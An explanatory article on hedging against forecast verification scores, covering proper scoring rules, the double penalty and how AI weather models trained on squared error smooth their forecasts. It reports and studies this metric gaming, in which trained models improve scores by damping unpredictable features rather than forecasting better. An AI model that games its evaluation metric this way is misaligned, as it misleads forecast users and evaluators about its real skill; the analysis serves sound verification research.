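# Hedging against a verification score: how trained forecasting models exploit the metric, with AI weather forecasting as the example

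## What does it mean to hedge against a forecast score?

Forecasters hedge against a score when they issue a forecast that differs from their actual judgment because they expect it to score better. A score, or metric, is a number calculated from a forecast and the matching outcome. Weather services usually use scores for forecast verification, which means comparing forecasts with what later happened. For most of the scores discussed here, lower is better. Meteorologists were writing about hedging in the 1960s, when the concern was human forecasters. The problem has returned because the newest weather models are neural networks, and developers train many of them on the same scores that forecasting centres then use to judge them. Such a model's score can improve even if its forecasts contain no more information about the coming weather.

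### Forecasts and the models that make them

A single-valued forecast gives one number, such as a maximum of 21 °C tomorrow. A probability forecast gives the chances of different outcomes. The most familiar is the chance of rain, which the US Weather Bureau made an official nationwide product in 1965. Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* defines it as the probability that at least a hundredth of an inch falls at a specific measuring site during the forecast period. Either kind of forecast is usually compared with climatology, the long-run distribution of weather at a place and season. If it rains on 30% of April days, a forecaster with no other information can say 30% every day, and a forecaster who claims skill ought to do better than that.

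A physics-based model computes the weather from the equations of the atmosphere. It starts from an analysis, a best estimate of the atmosphere's present state that combines observations with a model. The analysis always contains errors, which grow as the forecast runs on. Forecasting centres therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states, and the resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If 14 of an ensemble's 20 forecasts predict rain, 70% is a reasonable first guess at the chance of rain. Wilks traces the method to a 1969 paper by the meteorologist Edward Epstein, who proposed drawing the starting states at random in proportion to their likelihood and running each one forward.

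An AI weather model is a neural network that learned to predict the atmosphere from decades of past weather data instead of solving physical equations. Most of that data is reanalysis, an estimate of past weather around the world that a single unchanging system produces from several decades of observations. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists easy access to reanalyses among the important reasons why global AI models developed so fast. These models now run as public services at forecasting centres. They produce a forecast in seconds to minutes and often outscore physics-based models at medium range (roughly three days to two weeks ahead), but they still rely heavily on physics-based systems for their training data and starting states. Many of the scores quoted for AI models also use reanalysis as the "truth", so the same kind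 of data is used to train and evaluate them.

### Hedging as a gap between judgment and forecast

Hedging occurs "whenever a forecaster's judgment and forecast differ". This is the standard definition, from Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein in 1967 and Murphy again in 1978, as quoted in Wilson and Ebert's *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*. Wilson and Ebert give the example of a forecaster who believes an event has a 50% chance but forecasts 20% in the hope of a better verification score.

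Murphy's definition nearly reverses the everyday meaning of hedging. In ordinary speech, a forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" is hedging, and one who says "it will rain" is not. But if she believes the chance is 70%, Murphy's definition counts the 70% forecast as unhedged and "it will rain" as hedged. Wilson and Ebert accept that this makes almost every yes-or-no forecast hedged, since hardly anyone is certain about tomorrow's weather. They also describe hedging in the everyday sense on weather maps, where it means forecasting systems too weakly or placing sharp features such as fronts less precisely. They were writing about human forecasters, but their description also fits what AI models later did under squared error.

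Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, distinguished three kinds of goodness: the match between the forecast and the forecaster's judgment, the match between forecasts and outcomes, and the benefit people get from acting on the forecast. A score measures only the match with outcomes. If the score is badly chosen, a forecaster can improve her score by issuing a forecast that differs from her judgment. This matters even to readers who care only about the weather, because someone deciding whether to cover the crops then gets a number that no longer reflects what the forecaster knows.

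More recent writing tends to blame the score. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, a paper from March 2026, calls a score susceptible to hedging if it encourages a forecaster to submit something other than her true judgment. Under this definition, one can calculate whether a score is susceptible to hedging.

### Rain with probability 0.7

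Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7. One natural-looking score is the absolute error, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. If she says 0.7, she loses 0.3 when it rains and 0.7 when it stays dry. Over a hundred such days she expects 70 wet ones and 30 dry ones, so her expected total loss is 70 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.7 = 42, or 0.42 a day. If she says 1 instead, she loses nothing on the wet days and 1 on each of the 30 dry ones, or 0.30 a day, so she expects a better score from exaggerating than from reporting what she believes.

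The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one, for an average of 0.21. A forecast of 1 still averages 0.30. Lower scores are better, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

| Stated probability | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
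|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (her belief) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The general formulas show why the two columns behave so differently. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is $q$ but states $p$. Mitchell and Ferro's *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* gives her expected absolute error as $p + q - 2pq$. For a fixed $q$ this is a straight line in $p$, so she minimizes it by stating 1 when $q$ is above one half and 0 when $q$ is below, rather than an intermediate probability. When $q$ is exactly one half, every $p$ gives the same expected error.

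The expected Brier score is $p^2 - 2pq + q$, which can be rearranged as

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and the forecaster's choice of forecast doesn't affect it. The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for reporting a probability $p$ that differs from her belief $q$, and it is zero only when she reports what she believes.

A score for probability forecasts is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the absolute error is not proper. The distinction matters because a score that gave every forecast the same mark would also be proper, but it would give the forecaster no reason to report what she believes.

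A small, sensible-looking change to a strictly proper score can also make it improper. Weather offices often issue ranges, such as a 10–20% chance of rain, and an obvious way to score a range is to apply the Brier score to its midpoint. Mitchell and Ferro prove that this is proper only if all the ranges have equal width. Suppose, for example, that two neighbouring ranges are 12.5–25% and 25–50%, with midpoints at 18.75% and 37.5%. A forecaster who believes 27% is nearer to the lower midpoint, so she expects a better score from issuing 12.5–25%, even though that range excludes her own belief. Propriety can also be lost by converting the Brier score to a skill score, which expresses a score relative to a baseline such as climatology. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that the skill score is improper if the baseline comes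 from the same sample of outcomes used to test the forecasts, though the defect fades as the sample grows.

### When the forecast has to be one number

Many forecasts are single numbers, and the first generation of AI weather models produced nothing else. Honesty is harder to define for these forecasts. A forecaster who thinks tomorrow's rainfall could be anything from 0 to 30 mm has a whole distribution in mind, and she has to choose one number to summarize it.

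Murphy and Harald Daan dealt with this in 1985 by supposing that forecasters receive a directive, an instruction for turning a probability distribution into a single forecast, such as "give the mean" or "give the median". A score is consistent with a directive if following the directive gives the best expected score. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, turned this idea into a general theory. One can also start from the score and derive the optimal forecast (technically, the Bayes act), which is the number that minimises the expected score given what the forecaster knows. Every score determines an optimal forecast, even if the person who chose the score did not have one in mind.

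The optimal forecast for squared error is the mean. If the uncertain outcome $Y$ has mean $\mu$, the expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is the variance of $Y$ plus $(x-\mu)^2$. The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when $x=\mu$. For absolute error, the optimal forecast is the median. Raising the forecast by a millimetre increases the error by a millimetre when the outcome is below the forecast and reduces it by a millimetre when the outcome is above, so the expected error is smallest where the two are equally likely.

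If a day has a 70% chance of no rain and a 30% chance of exactly 10 mm, the mean rainfall is 3 mm and the median is zero. The expected squared error is 21 for a forecast of 3 mm and 30 for a forecast of zero. The expected absolute error is 4.2 for 3 mm and 3 for zero. The better forecast therefore depends on the score, even though the forecaster's knowledge is the same. Squared error favors 3 mm even though the actual rainfall will be either zero or 10 mm.

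A simulation by Gneiting shows how far a mismatch can distort a comparison. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price on each of 100,000 days. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and always forecasts the true mean. The "optimist" always says 5, and the "pessimist" always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, because the prices are so skewed that most of them lie far below their mean.

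Gneiting then tells the statistician which score will apply. She becomes "Mr. Bayes", who issues the optimal forecast for that score. For absolute error, this is the median, about 0.455 times the mean. Mr. Bayes has the same information about prices as the statistician had, so the error falls from 0.97 to 0.86 only because he chose his forecast to suit the score. Nobody would object to the change if the statistician had been told from the start to give the median. If she had been told to give the mean, or told nothing, a reader of the league table would mistake the 11% reduction in error for better insight into prices.

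### The CRPS

An ensemble or any other forecast distribution needs a score of its own, and the one that weather forecasters use most for a single quantity is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is no higher than $z$, and let $y$ be the outcome. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

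where $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ equals 1 if the outcome was no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is a Brier score. For temperature, the formula takes the event "no warmer than 10 °C", computes the Brier score for the probability that the forecast gave it, does the same at every other threshold, and adds up the results. The honest probability is the best answer at each threshold, so the honest distribution is the best answer overall. The CRPS is strictly proper for any forecast distribution with a finite mean.

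An equivalent form is easier to apply to an ensemble:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

with $X$ and $X'$ drawn independently from the forecast. In words, it is the average distance of the members from the outcome, minus half the average distance of the members from one another. Suppose a two-member ensemble forecasts 10 °C and 14 °C and the temperature turns out to be 11 °C. The members miss by 1 and 3 degrees, an average of 2. Two random draws from the ensemble pick different members half the time, so their average distance is 2 degrees, and half of that is 1. The CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1 degree. With only one member the second term vanishes and the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

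The subtracted term rewards spread, and the first term penalizes spread that carries members away from the outcome. Small ensembles score slightly worse than the distribution they sample, so developers often use "fair" versions of the score. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) explains that these versions correct the bias that comes from a limited number of members. The CRPS scores one quantity at one place. To score a whole map, one computes it at every grid point and averages the results.

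### What training changes

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. This is Goodhart's law, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Squared error was a useful sign of a good weather model as long as the main way to lower it was to predict the weather better. Training a model to minimize squared error makes that measure a target.

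A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers. In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere on a past date and produces a forecast for a later date. A program compares the forecast with the reanalysis for that later date using a loss function, the score that training is meant to minimise. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each number would reduce the loss, and shifts them all slightly in those directions. It goes through decades of data this way many times.

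Suppose the past data contain a hundred rainy-season mornings that the network cannot tell apart, so it has to give the same chance of rain for all of them, and that rain followed on 70. If the loss is absolute error and the output is currently 0.7, raising the output by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.01 on each of the 70 wet days and raises it by 0.01 on each of the 30 dry ones, so the training step raises it. The same is true at any output below 1, so the output climbs until it reaches 1. With the Brier score as the loss, the upward and downward pushes cancel at 0.7, and the output stays there. For a single-valued forecast of temperature or wind, training on squared error pulls the network towards the mean of the outcomes that followed similar mornings. In general, training moves the network towards the forecast that minimises its expected loss. How close it gets depends on the amount of data,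 the size of the network and the length of the training.

In Murphy's definition, a human hedger holds a belief, knows the scoring formula, and decides to say something else. The network reaches the same output through many small corrections, without anyone intending to deceive, and whether this should be called "hedging" is disputed. The effect on the league table is the same either way. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, note that when people develop, select or tune forecasting systems by optimising a score, the score can improve because the system has better information or because it has shifted towards whatever the score rewards. A lower score alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

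Training a model on a score also amounts, in Gneiting's terms, to disclosing the score in advance. That would be fair if every competitor received the same disclosure, but a physics-based model gets most of its behaviour from equations that contain no verification score. When the two are ranked by squared error, the AI model is therefore usually the only one built for that test. The difference is one of degree, since physics-based models also contain adjustable parts that developers calibrate with scores in view, and Dueben and colleagues warn against giving them "a free pass" for that reason. Still, developers calibrate only a limited number of settings this way, whereas gradient training adjusts the whole network.

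In October 2025, two international working groups, one on verification research and one on numerical experimentation, discussed this problem at a workshop in Montreal and online. Environment and Climate Change Canada hosted it, and more than 200 experts took part. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, reported the workshop's main message that December in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025). The message was that verification scores used to be applied after a forecast was made, to assess its quality, but many AI systems now use the same scores during training, so the metric can shape how the model behaves. The participants said that some metrics can produce forecasts that are too smooth and that others can lead to too much rain.

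Specialists at the workshop described a mechanism but gave no figures for the size of its effect. As part of the workshop's plan, the groups behind WP-MIP, a model comparison project, agreed to test AI and physics-based models on one shared global dataset and to assess physical consistency, extreme events and tropical cyclones as well as the basic scores. They also want to keep training data separate from test data. The organisers' programme, Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Verification of AI-models in Operational Centers* (2025), had listed a related worry, "incestuousness", which means verifying a model against its own analysis. Verification researchers met again in Reading in June 2026. The announcement for that meeting, WMO's *Ver-AI Workshop on Verification of AI-Based Meteorological Forecasts*, described AI forecasts as having very promising skill on simple measures such as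 mean squared error, but called the in-depth assessment of their quality "still very incomplete".

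## Why does a smoother forecast get a lower squared error?

Suppose a forecaster knows that a storm of strength $A$ will strike one of two towns tomorrow, with an even chance for each. If she forecasts the whole storm at one town, half the time she is right and has no error. The other half of the time she is wrong by $A$ at both towns, because one gets no storm and the other gets a storm she didn't forecast. Her total squared error is then $2A^2$, so her expected total is $A^2$. If she forecasts a storm of strength $A/2$ at both towns, she is wrong by $A/2$ at each wherever the storm strikes, and her total squared error is always $A^2/4 + A^2/4 = A^2/2$. This is half the expected total of the first forecast, even though she knows that two half-strength storms will not happen.

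The mean outcome at each town is half a storm, and forecasting the mean minimizes the expected squared error. The same is true with more than two towns. If the storm is equally likely to strike any of $n$ places, naming one place gives an expected squared error of $2A^2(1-1/n)$, and forecasting $A/n$ everywhere gives exactly half that. With ten places, the two errors are $1.8A^2$ and $0.9A^2$. Forecasting no storm at all gives an error of $A^2$, which is also much lower than the error from naming one place.

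### The double penalty

A forecast storm of the right size in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the real storm was and once where the forecast put it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and later papers usually credit the idea to *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors* (Hoffman and colleagues, 1995). That paper splits forecast error into the displacement error that disappears when the forecast is moved to fit the analysis better, the error that a change of amplitude accounts for, and the remainder. The error for a well-shaped storm 200 km off course is mostly displacement. Squared error compares forecast and outcome one grid point at a time, so once the two storms no longer overlap, it is the same however far apart they are.

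For a long time this was mainly a nuisance for people improving physics-based models. Goeber and Wilson, two Met Office scientists, described it in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?* A finer model can forecast a narrow rain band that a coarser model can't, but it scores worse if the band is slightly out of place. In their simplest example, a block of rain fills half the area and the coarse model forecasts rain at half that intensity everywhere. The finer model has the lower error only if its block overlaps more than three quarters of the real one. In a more realistic case, with a narrow front on top of a broad weather system, the forecast without the front had the lower error once the front was misplaced by more than about a fifth of its wavelength.

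Such a threshold can be derived from a single wave. If a forecast has a wave of the right amplitude $A$ but displaces it by a fraction $d$ of its wavelength, the average squared error is $A^2(1-\cos 2\pi d)$. Leaving the wave out gives an error of $A^2/2$. The two are equal when $d$ is one sixth, so for a feature with a wavelength of 300 km, omission gives the lower error once the displacement exceeds 50 km. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but puts the threshold at about half a wavelength. This is a mistake, because at half a wavelength the error has already reached its maximum of $2A^2$.

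### How much damping is best

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between drawing a feature at full strength and leaving it out. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, worked out the best strength in between. Let $Y$ be the observed departure from climatology, in units that give it a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Let $X$ be the forecast departure, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the outcome. A forecast with realistic variability has $\sigma = 1$. The expected squared error is

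$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2 = \sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho = (\sigma-\rho)^2 + (1-\rho^2).$$

The second term depends only on how well the forecast tracks the weather. The first term is zero when $\sigma = \rho$. Unless the forecast is perfect, $\rho$ is below 1, so squared error is lowest when the forecast varies less than the real weather.

The table shows what happens at a correlation of 0.6.

| Forecast variability $\sigma$ | Expected squared error when $\rho = 0.6$ |
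|---|---|
| 0 (climatology every day) | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 1 (realistic) | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 |

Damping the forecast to 0.6 of realistic variability lowers the error by 20%, from 0.80 to 0.64. This takes no new knowledge of the weather, because the forecaster only multiplies every departure from normal by 0.6. "5 degrees warmer than usual" becomes "3 degrees warmer than usual", and a reader who knows the factor can divide by it to recover the original forecast. A forecast with four fifths of its variability removed has an error of 0.80, the same as the realistic one.

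Goeber and Wilson had reached the same rule by a different method. They did not recommend it, and described it under a heading about how to "cheat" with smoother forecasts. They called the practice hedging and noted that good forecasts gain less from it. The proportional reduction in squared error is $(1-\rho)/2$, which is 5% when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.9 and 40% when it is 0.2.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for a long forecast. Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, found about that value for a single ten-day forecast from the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). When the correlation is below 0.5, a forecast with realistic variability does worse than climatology, because its expected error, $2-2\rho$, exceeds 1.

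The results in *Learning to Advect* (2026) show this for ten-day forecasts in 2020 at the 500 hPa level, about 5.5 km up. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 823 m²/s² for climatology and 843 for a single member of GenCast, an AI ensemble designed to produce realistic-looking weather. FuXi and Baguan, two AI models that produce one forecast each, scored 634 and 628. A realistic draw from a correct distribution will always have a much larger error than that distribution's mean, so these figures alone do not show that GenCast has nothing to offer at ten days.

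The same paper introduces an AI model called PARADIS, whose developers tried to preserve realistic variability. At five days, PARADIS had a slightly lower error than FuXi and Baguan (272 against 280 and 275). At ten days its error was 748, far higher than theirs. Beyond about day five, FuXi and Baguan lost much of their forecast activity, meaning that their forecasts departed less strongly from climatology. According to the formula, this loss should lower their error, but the comparison can't show how much of the ten-day gap it explains, because the models differ in other ways too.

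### Why small features go first

Forecasters can often place a large low-pressure system several days ahead without knowing where the showers inside it will be, so the best amount of damping depends on the size of the feature. To calculate that amount for each size, one can write a weather map as a sum of waves of different lengths. The wavenumber $k$ is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, so the wavelength is about 40,000 km divided by $k$. Wavenumber 5 corresponds to 8,000 km and wavenumber 100 to 400 km.

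Two quantities describe a forecast at each wavenumber. The power spectrum, $P_k$, measures how much variability the map has at that scale, and comes from squaring the sizes of the waves and adding them up. The coherence, $C_k$, is the correlation between the forecast waves and the real ones. It is 1 if their crests and troughs line up exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. For a forecast $x$ and an analysis $y$, Subich and colleagues show that the squared error over the whole globe is

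$$\mathrm{MSE} = \sum_k \Big[P_k(x) + P_k(y) - 2\sqrt{P_k(x)\,P_k(y)}\;C_k\Big].$$

Each bracket has the same form as the earlier formula, with coherence in place of correlation. The error at each scale is lowest when the amplitude ratio, $\sqrt{P_k(x)/P_k(y)}$, equals the coherence. If the coherence at some scale is 0.3, the forecast that minimises squared error has waves at that scale that are 30% as tall as the real ones. They have 9% of the real waves' energy, because energy is proportional to the square of amplitude.

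Coherence falls faster for small features partly because the same displacement is a larger fraction of their wavelength. An error of 50 km shifts a 200 km wave by a quarter of its length, which brings the coherence to zero. The same error shifts an 8,000 km wave by less than a hundredth of its length and leaves the coherence above 0.999. Displacements also grow with lead time, so the loss of coherence spreads from small scales to larger ones. At short lead times, damping noticeably lowers the squared error only for the finest detail, but by ten days it does so for much larger features too.

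Slightly damping large waves can lower the squared error more than nearly erasing small ones, even though the missing small waves are easier to see on a map. *FastNet* (2025), a paper on loss functions for an AI weather model of that name, points out that atmospheric power falls steeply with wavenumber, roughly as $k^{-3}$ for features between 5,000 and 1,000 km and more gently at smaller scales. Large scales therefore dominate the total error. As a rough illustration, if the cube law held throughout, wavenumber 10 would have a thousand times the power of wavenumber 100. Ideal damping at any scale reduces the error by $P_k(y)(1-C_k)^2$. If the coherence is 0.9 at wavenumber 10 and 0.1 at wavenumber 100, the reduction is 1000 × 0.01 = 10 units for the large waves and 1 × 0.81 = 0.81 for the small ones, a ratio of about twelve.

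These weights also affect what a network learns. Predicting small features well would hardly reduce its total loss, so training pushes it only weakly to do so.

### The pattern during training

The formula gives the forecast that would minimise squared error, but a real network might not learn to produce it. Subich and colleagues checked this by tracking a coarse version of GraphCast (1 degree grid spacing, about 110 km), an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, as it trained. At intervals they measured its amplitude ratio and coherence at wavenumber 100 for temperature about 1.5 km above the ground.

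An untrained network produces random output. After a rapid adjustment, the amplitude ratio and the coherence stayed close together for the rest of training. The network first smoothed out most of the 400 km features. As it slowly learned to predict some of them, coherence and amplitude rose together. Subich and colleagues conclude that conventional networks learn to smooth fine scales faster than they learn to predict them.

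This first phase trained the network only on six-hour forecasts. In a second phase, the developers lengthened the forecasts by six hours every thousand training batches, up to 72 hours, and the network started each new step from its own output. Forecasts for the longer lead times became smoother as the training went on, as the formula predicts, because the loss now included errors at lead times when 400 km features have much lower coherence. In *WP-MIP*, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) similarly describe AI models trained on squared error as lowering their loss by removing smaller features that they predict poorly, which avoids the double penalty.

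The training curves cover only one variable at one scale in one model, but temperature near the ground offers a useful check. It has a lot of fine detail because mountains are colder than valleys, and GraphCast hardly smooths it at all. Subich and colleagues attribute this to the fixed map of land elevation that the network always receives as input. The map makes the fine detail predictable, so damping it would raise the squared error. If the network were unable to produce fine detail, it would have smoothed the temperature field too.

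Training on absolute error instead of squared error also produces forecasts that are too smooth. The optimal forecast for absolute error is the median, and when a small feature could be in many places, the median, like the mean, is close to ordinary weather at most of them. Subich and colleagues took a finer-resolution version of GraphCast and trained one copy further on squared error and another on absolute error. Both copies smoothed fine scales too much, though the one trained on absolute error was moderately sharper for features between about 250 and 1,250 km. The study mainly tested a modified loss that removes the reward for damping.

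### Smoothing and the anomaly correlation

Forecasting centres often publish the anomaly correlation alongside squared error. It is the correlation between the forecast's departures from climatology and the observed ones, and higher is better. Multiplying every forecast departure by 0.6 doesn't change this correlation, but Bonavita and Geer (2026) warn in *Separating the signal from the noise* that smoothing can generally improve both scores, even to the point where the forecast becomes unrealistic.

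Smoothing rarely damps all features equally. Suppose large features account for 64% of the variance of the real weather and small features for 36%. A model predicts the large features perfectly, but its small features, though realistic in strength, are unrelated to the real ones.

| Forecast | Squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic variability at both scales | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Everything multiplied by 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
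| Small features removed | 0.36 | 0.80 |

Uniform damping improves only the squared error. Filtering out the unpredictable features improves both scores and halves the squared error, even though the forecast of the large features is no better than before. A network trained on squared error learns this filtering because the best amplitude at each scale depends on the coherence at that scale.

Filtering well does take some knowledge. The filter has to separate the features the model can predict from those it can't, and a network may also learn that some weather situations are more uncertain than others. This knowledge is about how reliable the forecast is, and it doesn't help anyone locate tomorrow's showers.

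Ensembles show the same effect in real forecasts. Averaging an ensemble's members keeps the features they all share and largely cancels those they put in different places. At day ten, for the 500 hPa level over the northern hemisphere, Bonavita and Geer found an anomaly correlation above 0.7 for the average of ECMWF's ensemble and about 0.6 for the single forecast that starts from the best analysis. The average also had the lower squared error. Its variability almost exactly matched the $\sigma = \rho$ rule, which gives the smallest error for a given correlation.

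Bonavita and Geer then multiplied each forecast's activity by its anomaly correlation to measure how much of the real departure from climatology it had captured. The single forecast scored 626 and the ensemble mean only 549. The ensemble mean scored lower because its members start from deliberately disturbed analyses and run with disturbed model physics, which makes each of them a slightly worse forecast. Averaging did not cause the gap, because on this measure the mean of a set of maps scores the same as the average of their individual scores, and the members did score about the same as their mean. Averaging cancelled enough noise for the ensemble mean to beat the single forecast on both standard scores, but it did not recover the signal lost to the disturbances.

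### Do other AI models lose the same detail?

GraphCast is only one design, but Garg and colleagues ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates between 2021 and 2024 and compared the energy in their forecasts with that in a reanalysis. They classed seven as trained on squared error, including a graph network, several transformers and a model that works directly with waves on a sphere. At day one, nearly all the models had realistic energy out to about wavenumber 150. By day five, the forecasts of the seven typically had less than half the real energy beyond about wavenumber 80 (500 km), and by day 15 the same was true beyond about wavenumber 30 (1,300 km). If amplitude matches coherence, half the energy corresponds to a coherence of about 0.7. The other three models, trained with probabilistic methods, kept their small-scale energy.

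Such different designs lose the same kind of detail, which suggests that the loss function is responsible, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Garg and colleagues took each model as published, with its own data, time step and training schedule, and they acknowledge that they can't separate these influences. Two of the seven, FuXi and FengWu, also had severe drifts in total energy, which smoothing alone doesn't explain. The label "trained on squared error" is also too broad, since the developers of Pangu-Weather and Aurora reported using absolute error. This matters less because absolute error also produced smooth forecasts in the GraphCast experiment.

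The size of the loss also varies more than the headline figures suggest. For wind at 500 hPa on day five, Garg and colleagues list the finest scale at which each model still has at least half the real energy. It is about wavenumber 55 for Nvidia's SFNO and 112 for ECMWF's AIFS, but above 270 for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora. They take the highest wavenumber that meets this threshold, even if the model fell below it at larger scales, so a little spurious fine-scale energy can make a smooth model look sharp. Subich and colleagues combined all of GraphCast's variables and found that its five-day forecasts had already lost a quarter of their energy at wavenumber 32. So the direction of the effect is well supported, but wavenumbers 80 and 30 are best read as rough markers.

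Garg and colleagues' second piece of evidence is that the ten models make similar mistakes. At the 500 hPa level, all ten shared about half of their error variance on day one and 62% around day eight. The correlation between any two models' errors averaged between 0.51 and 0.60. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the same limits whatever their design.

However, errors can be this correlated without the models sharing a flaw. Suppose two models each pick one realistic forecast at random, independently, from the same correct distribution of possible weather. Both forecasts are compared with the same outcome, so whatever was unpredictable about that outcome enters both errors, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If both models issued the exact mean of the distribution instead, their errors would be identical and the correlation would be 1. The measured correlations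 are much closer to 0.5. They are consistent with models that forecast the same unpredictable atmosphere and each add different errors, and they provide little evidence about whether a common loss function made the forecasts smooth.

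## How much of the AI models' lead over physics-based models comes from smoothing?

ECMWF continuously compares its operational AI model, AIFS Single, with its physics-based control forecast, usually on errors averaged over a large region. The AI model appears better in many of these comparisons, according to *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025). Models trained on squared error can gain part of such a lead by damping weather features whose position they can't predict. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues call the advantage AI models appear to get from this training "significant but potentially superficial".

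Researchers have tried to remove the advantage of smoothing by blurring both the AI and physics-based forecasts, splitting the error into two parts, and recalibrating both forecasts. None of these methods gives a single percentage for how much of the lead comes from smoothing. GraphCast, the AI model they have studied most, stays ahead of ECMWF's physics-based forecast in the middle of the atmosphere when this advantage is removed. Near the surface, the result depends on the method.

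These methods have to separate the effect of damping from the effect of better information. In a made-up example, a physics-based forecast has realistic variability and a correlation of 0.60 with the real departures from climatology. An AI forecast has slightly more information, with a correlation of 0.65, and damps its departures to 0.65 of realistic strength, the level that minimizes its error. In units of the real weather's standard deviation, the root-mean-square errors (RMSE) are 0.89 for the physics-based forecast and 0.76 for the AI forecast, a 15% lead for the AI. Damping the physics-based forecast to its own best level lowers its error to 0.80 and cuts the AI forecast's lead to 5%, so about two thirds of the original lead came from damping.

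### Plotting accuracy against activity

A quick way to check for smoothing is to look at a forecast's activity alongside its score. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) did this for Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. Beyond three days, Pangu-Weather's RMSE was as good as the ECMWF operational forecast's for the height of the 500 hPa level and for temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up). Its activity was also similar for both variables, so a general loss of activity can't explain the result.

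*Accuracy versus activity* (Ben Bouallègue, 2024) plots activity and accuracy on one chart for several AI models, at lead times from one to ten days. Activity is measured relative to ECMWF's analysis, and accuracy is the forecast's anomaly correlation relative to that of ECMWF's control forecast. For 500 hPa height over the northern extratropics, every AI model was less active than the analysis, and most had a higher correlation than the control forecast, especially at longer lead times.

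FuXi stood out because it resembled the ensemble mean after about day five, gaining much accuracy but losing much activity. ECMWF removed it from its public charts because it saw limited value for users in another product that resembled the ensemble mean. ECMWF's AIFS was also substantially more accurate than the control forecast, but its activity did not drift with lead time.

The chart is good for spotting a case like FuXi but less useful for measuring how much accuracy a model gained from a small loss of activity. Activity also includes variability at all scales, and large weather systems dominate the total, so a model can lose much of its fine detail while its position on the chart hardly changes.

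### Blurring both forecasts

Training on squared error over several days led GraphCast to blur its longer forecasts, whereas the equations in ECMWF's model do not cause blurring. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested whether GraphCast would still outperform ECMWF's model if both could blur their forecasts. The result is now historical, because the work dates from 2022–23, the test forecasts are from 2018, and ECMWF tends to upgrade its model once or twice a year.

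The original comparison covered 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times, from 12 hours to ten days, which makes 1,380 targets. GraphCast had a lower RMSE than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on 90.3% of them, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%. Most of the targets on which GraphCast did worse were in the stratosphere, where errors counted least in its training. With the highest level (50 hPa, about 20 km up) excluded, its RMSE was significantly lower on 96.9% of the remaining targets.

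To blur a forecast, Lam and colleagues wrote each map as a sum of waves and multiplied all waves of the same length by one number. They chose the numbers that gave the lowest squared error on forecasts from 2017, separately for each model, variable, height and lead time, and then applied them to 2018. In the notation used earlier for the power spectrum and coherence, the best multiplier at wavenumber $k$ is

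$$b_k = C_k\sqrt{P_k(y)/P_k(x)}.$$

This makes the amplitude ratio equal to the coherence. If training has already made them equal, the multiplier is 1 and the filter changes nothing. ECMWF's forecast therefore needed more blurring than GraphCast's.

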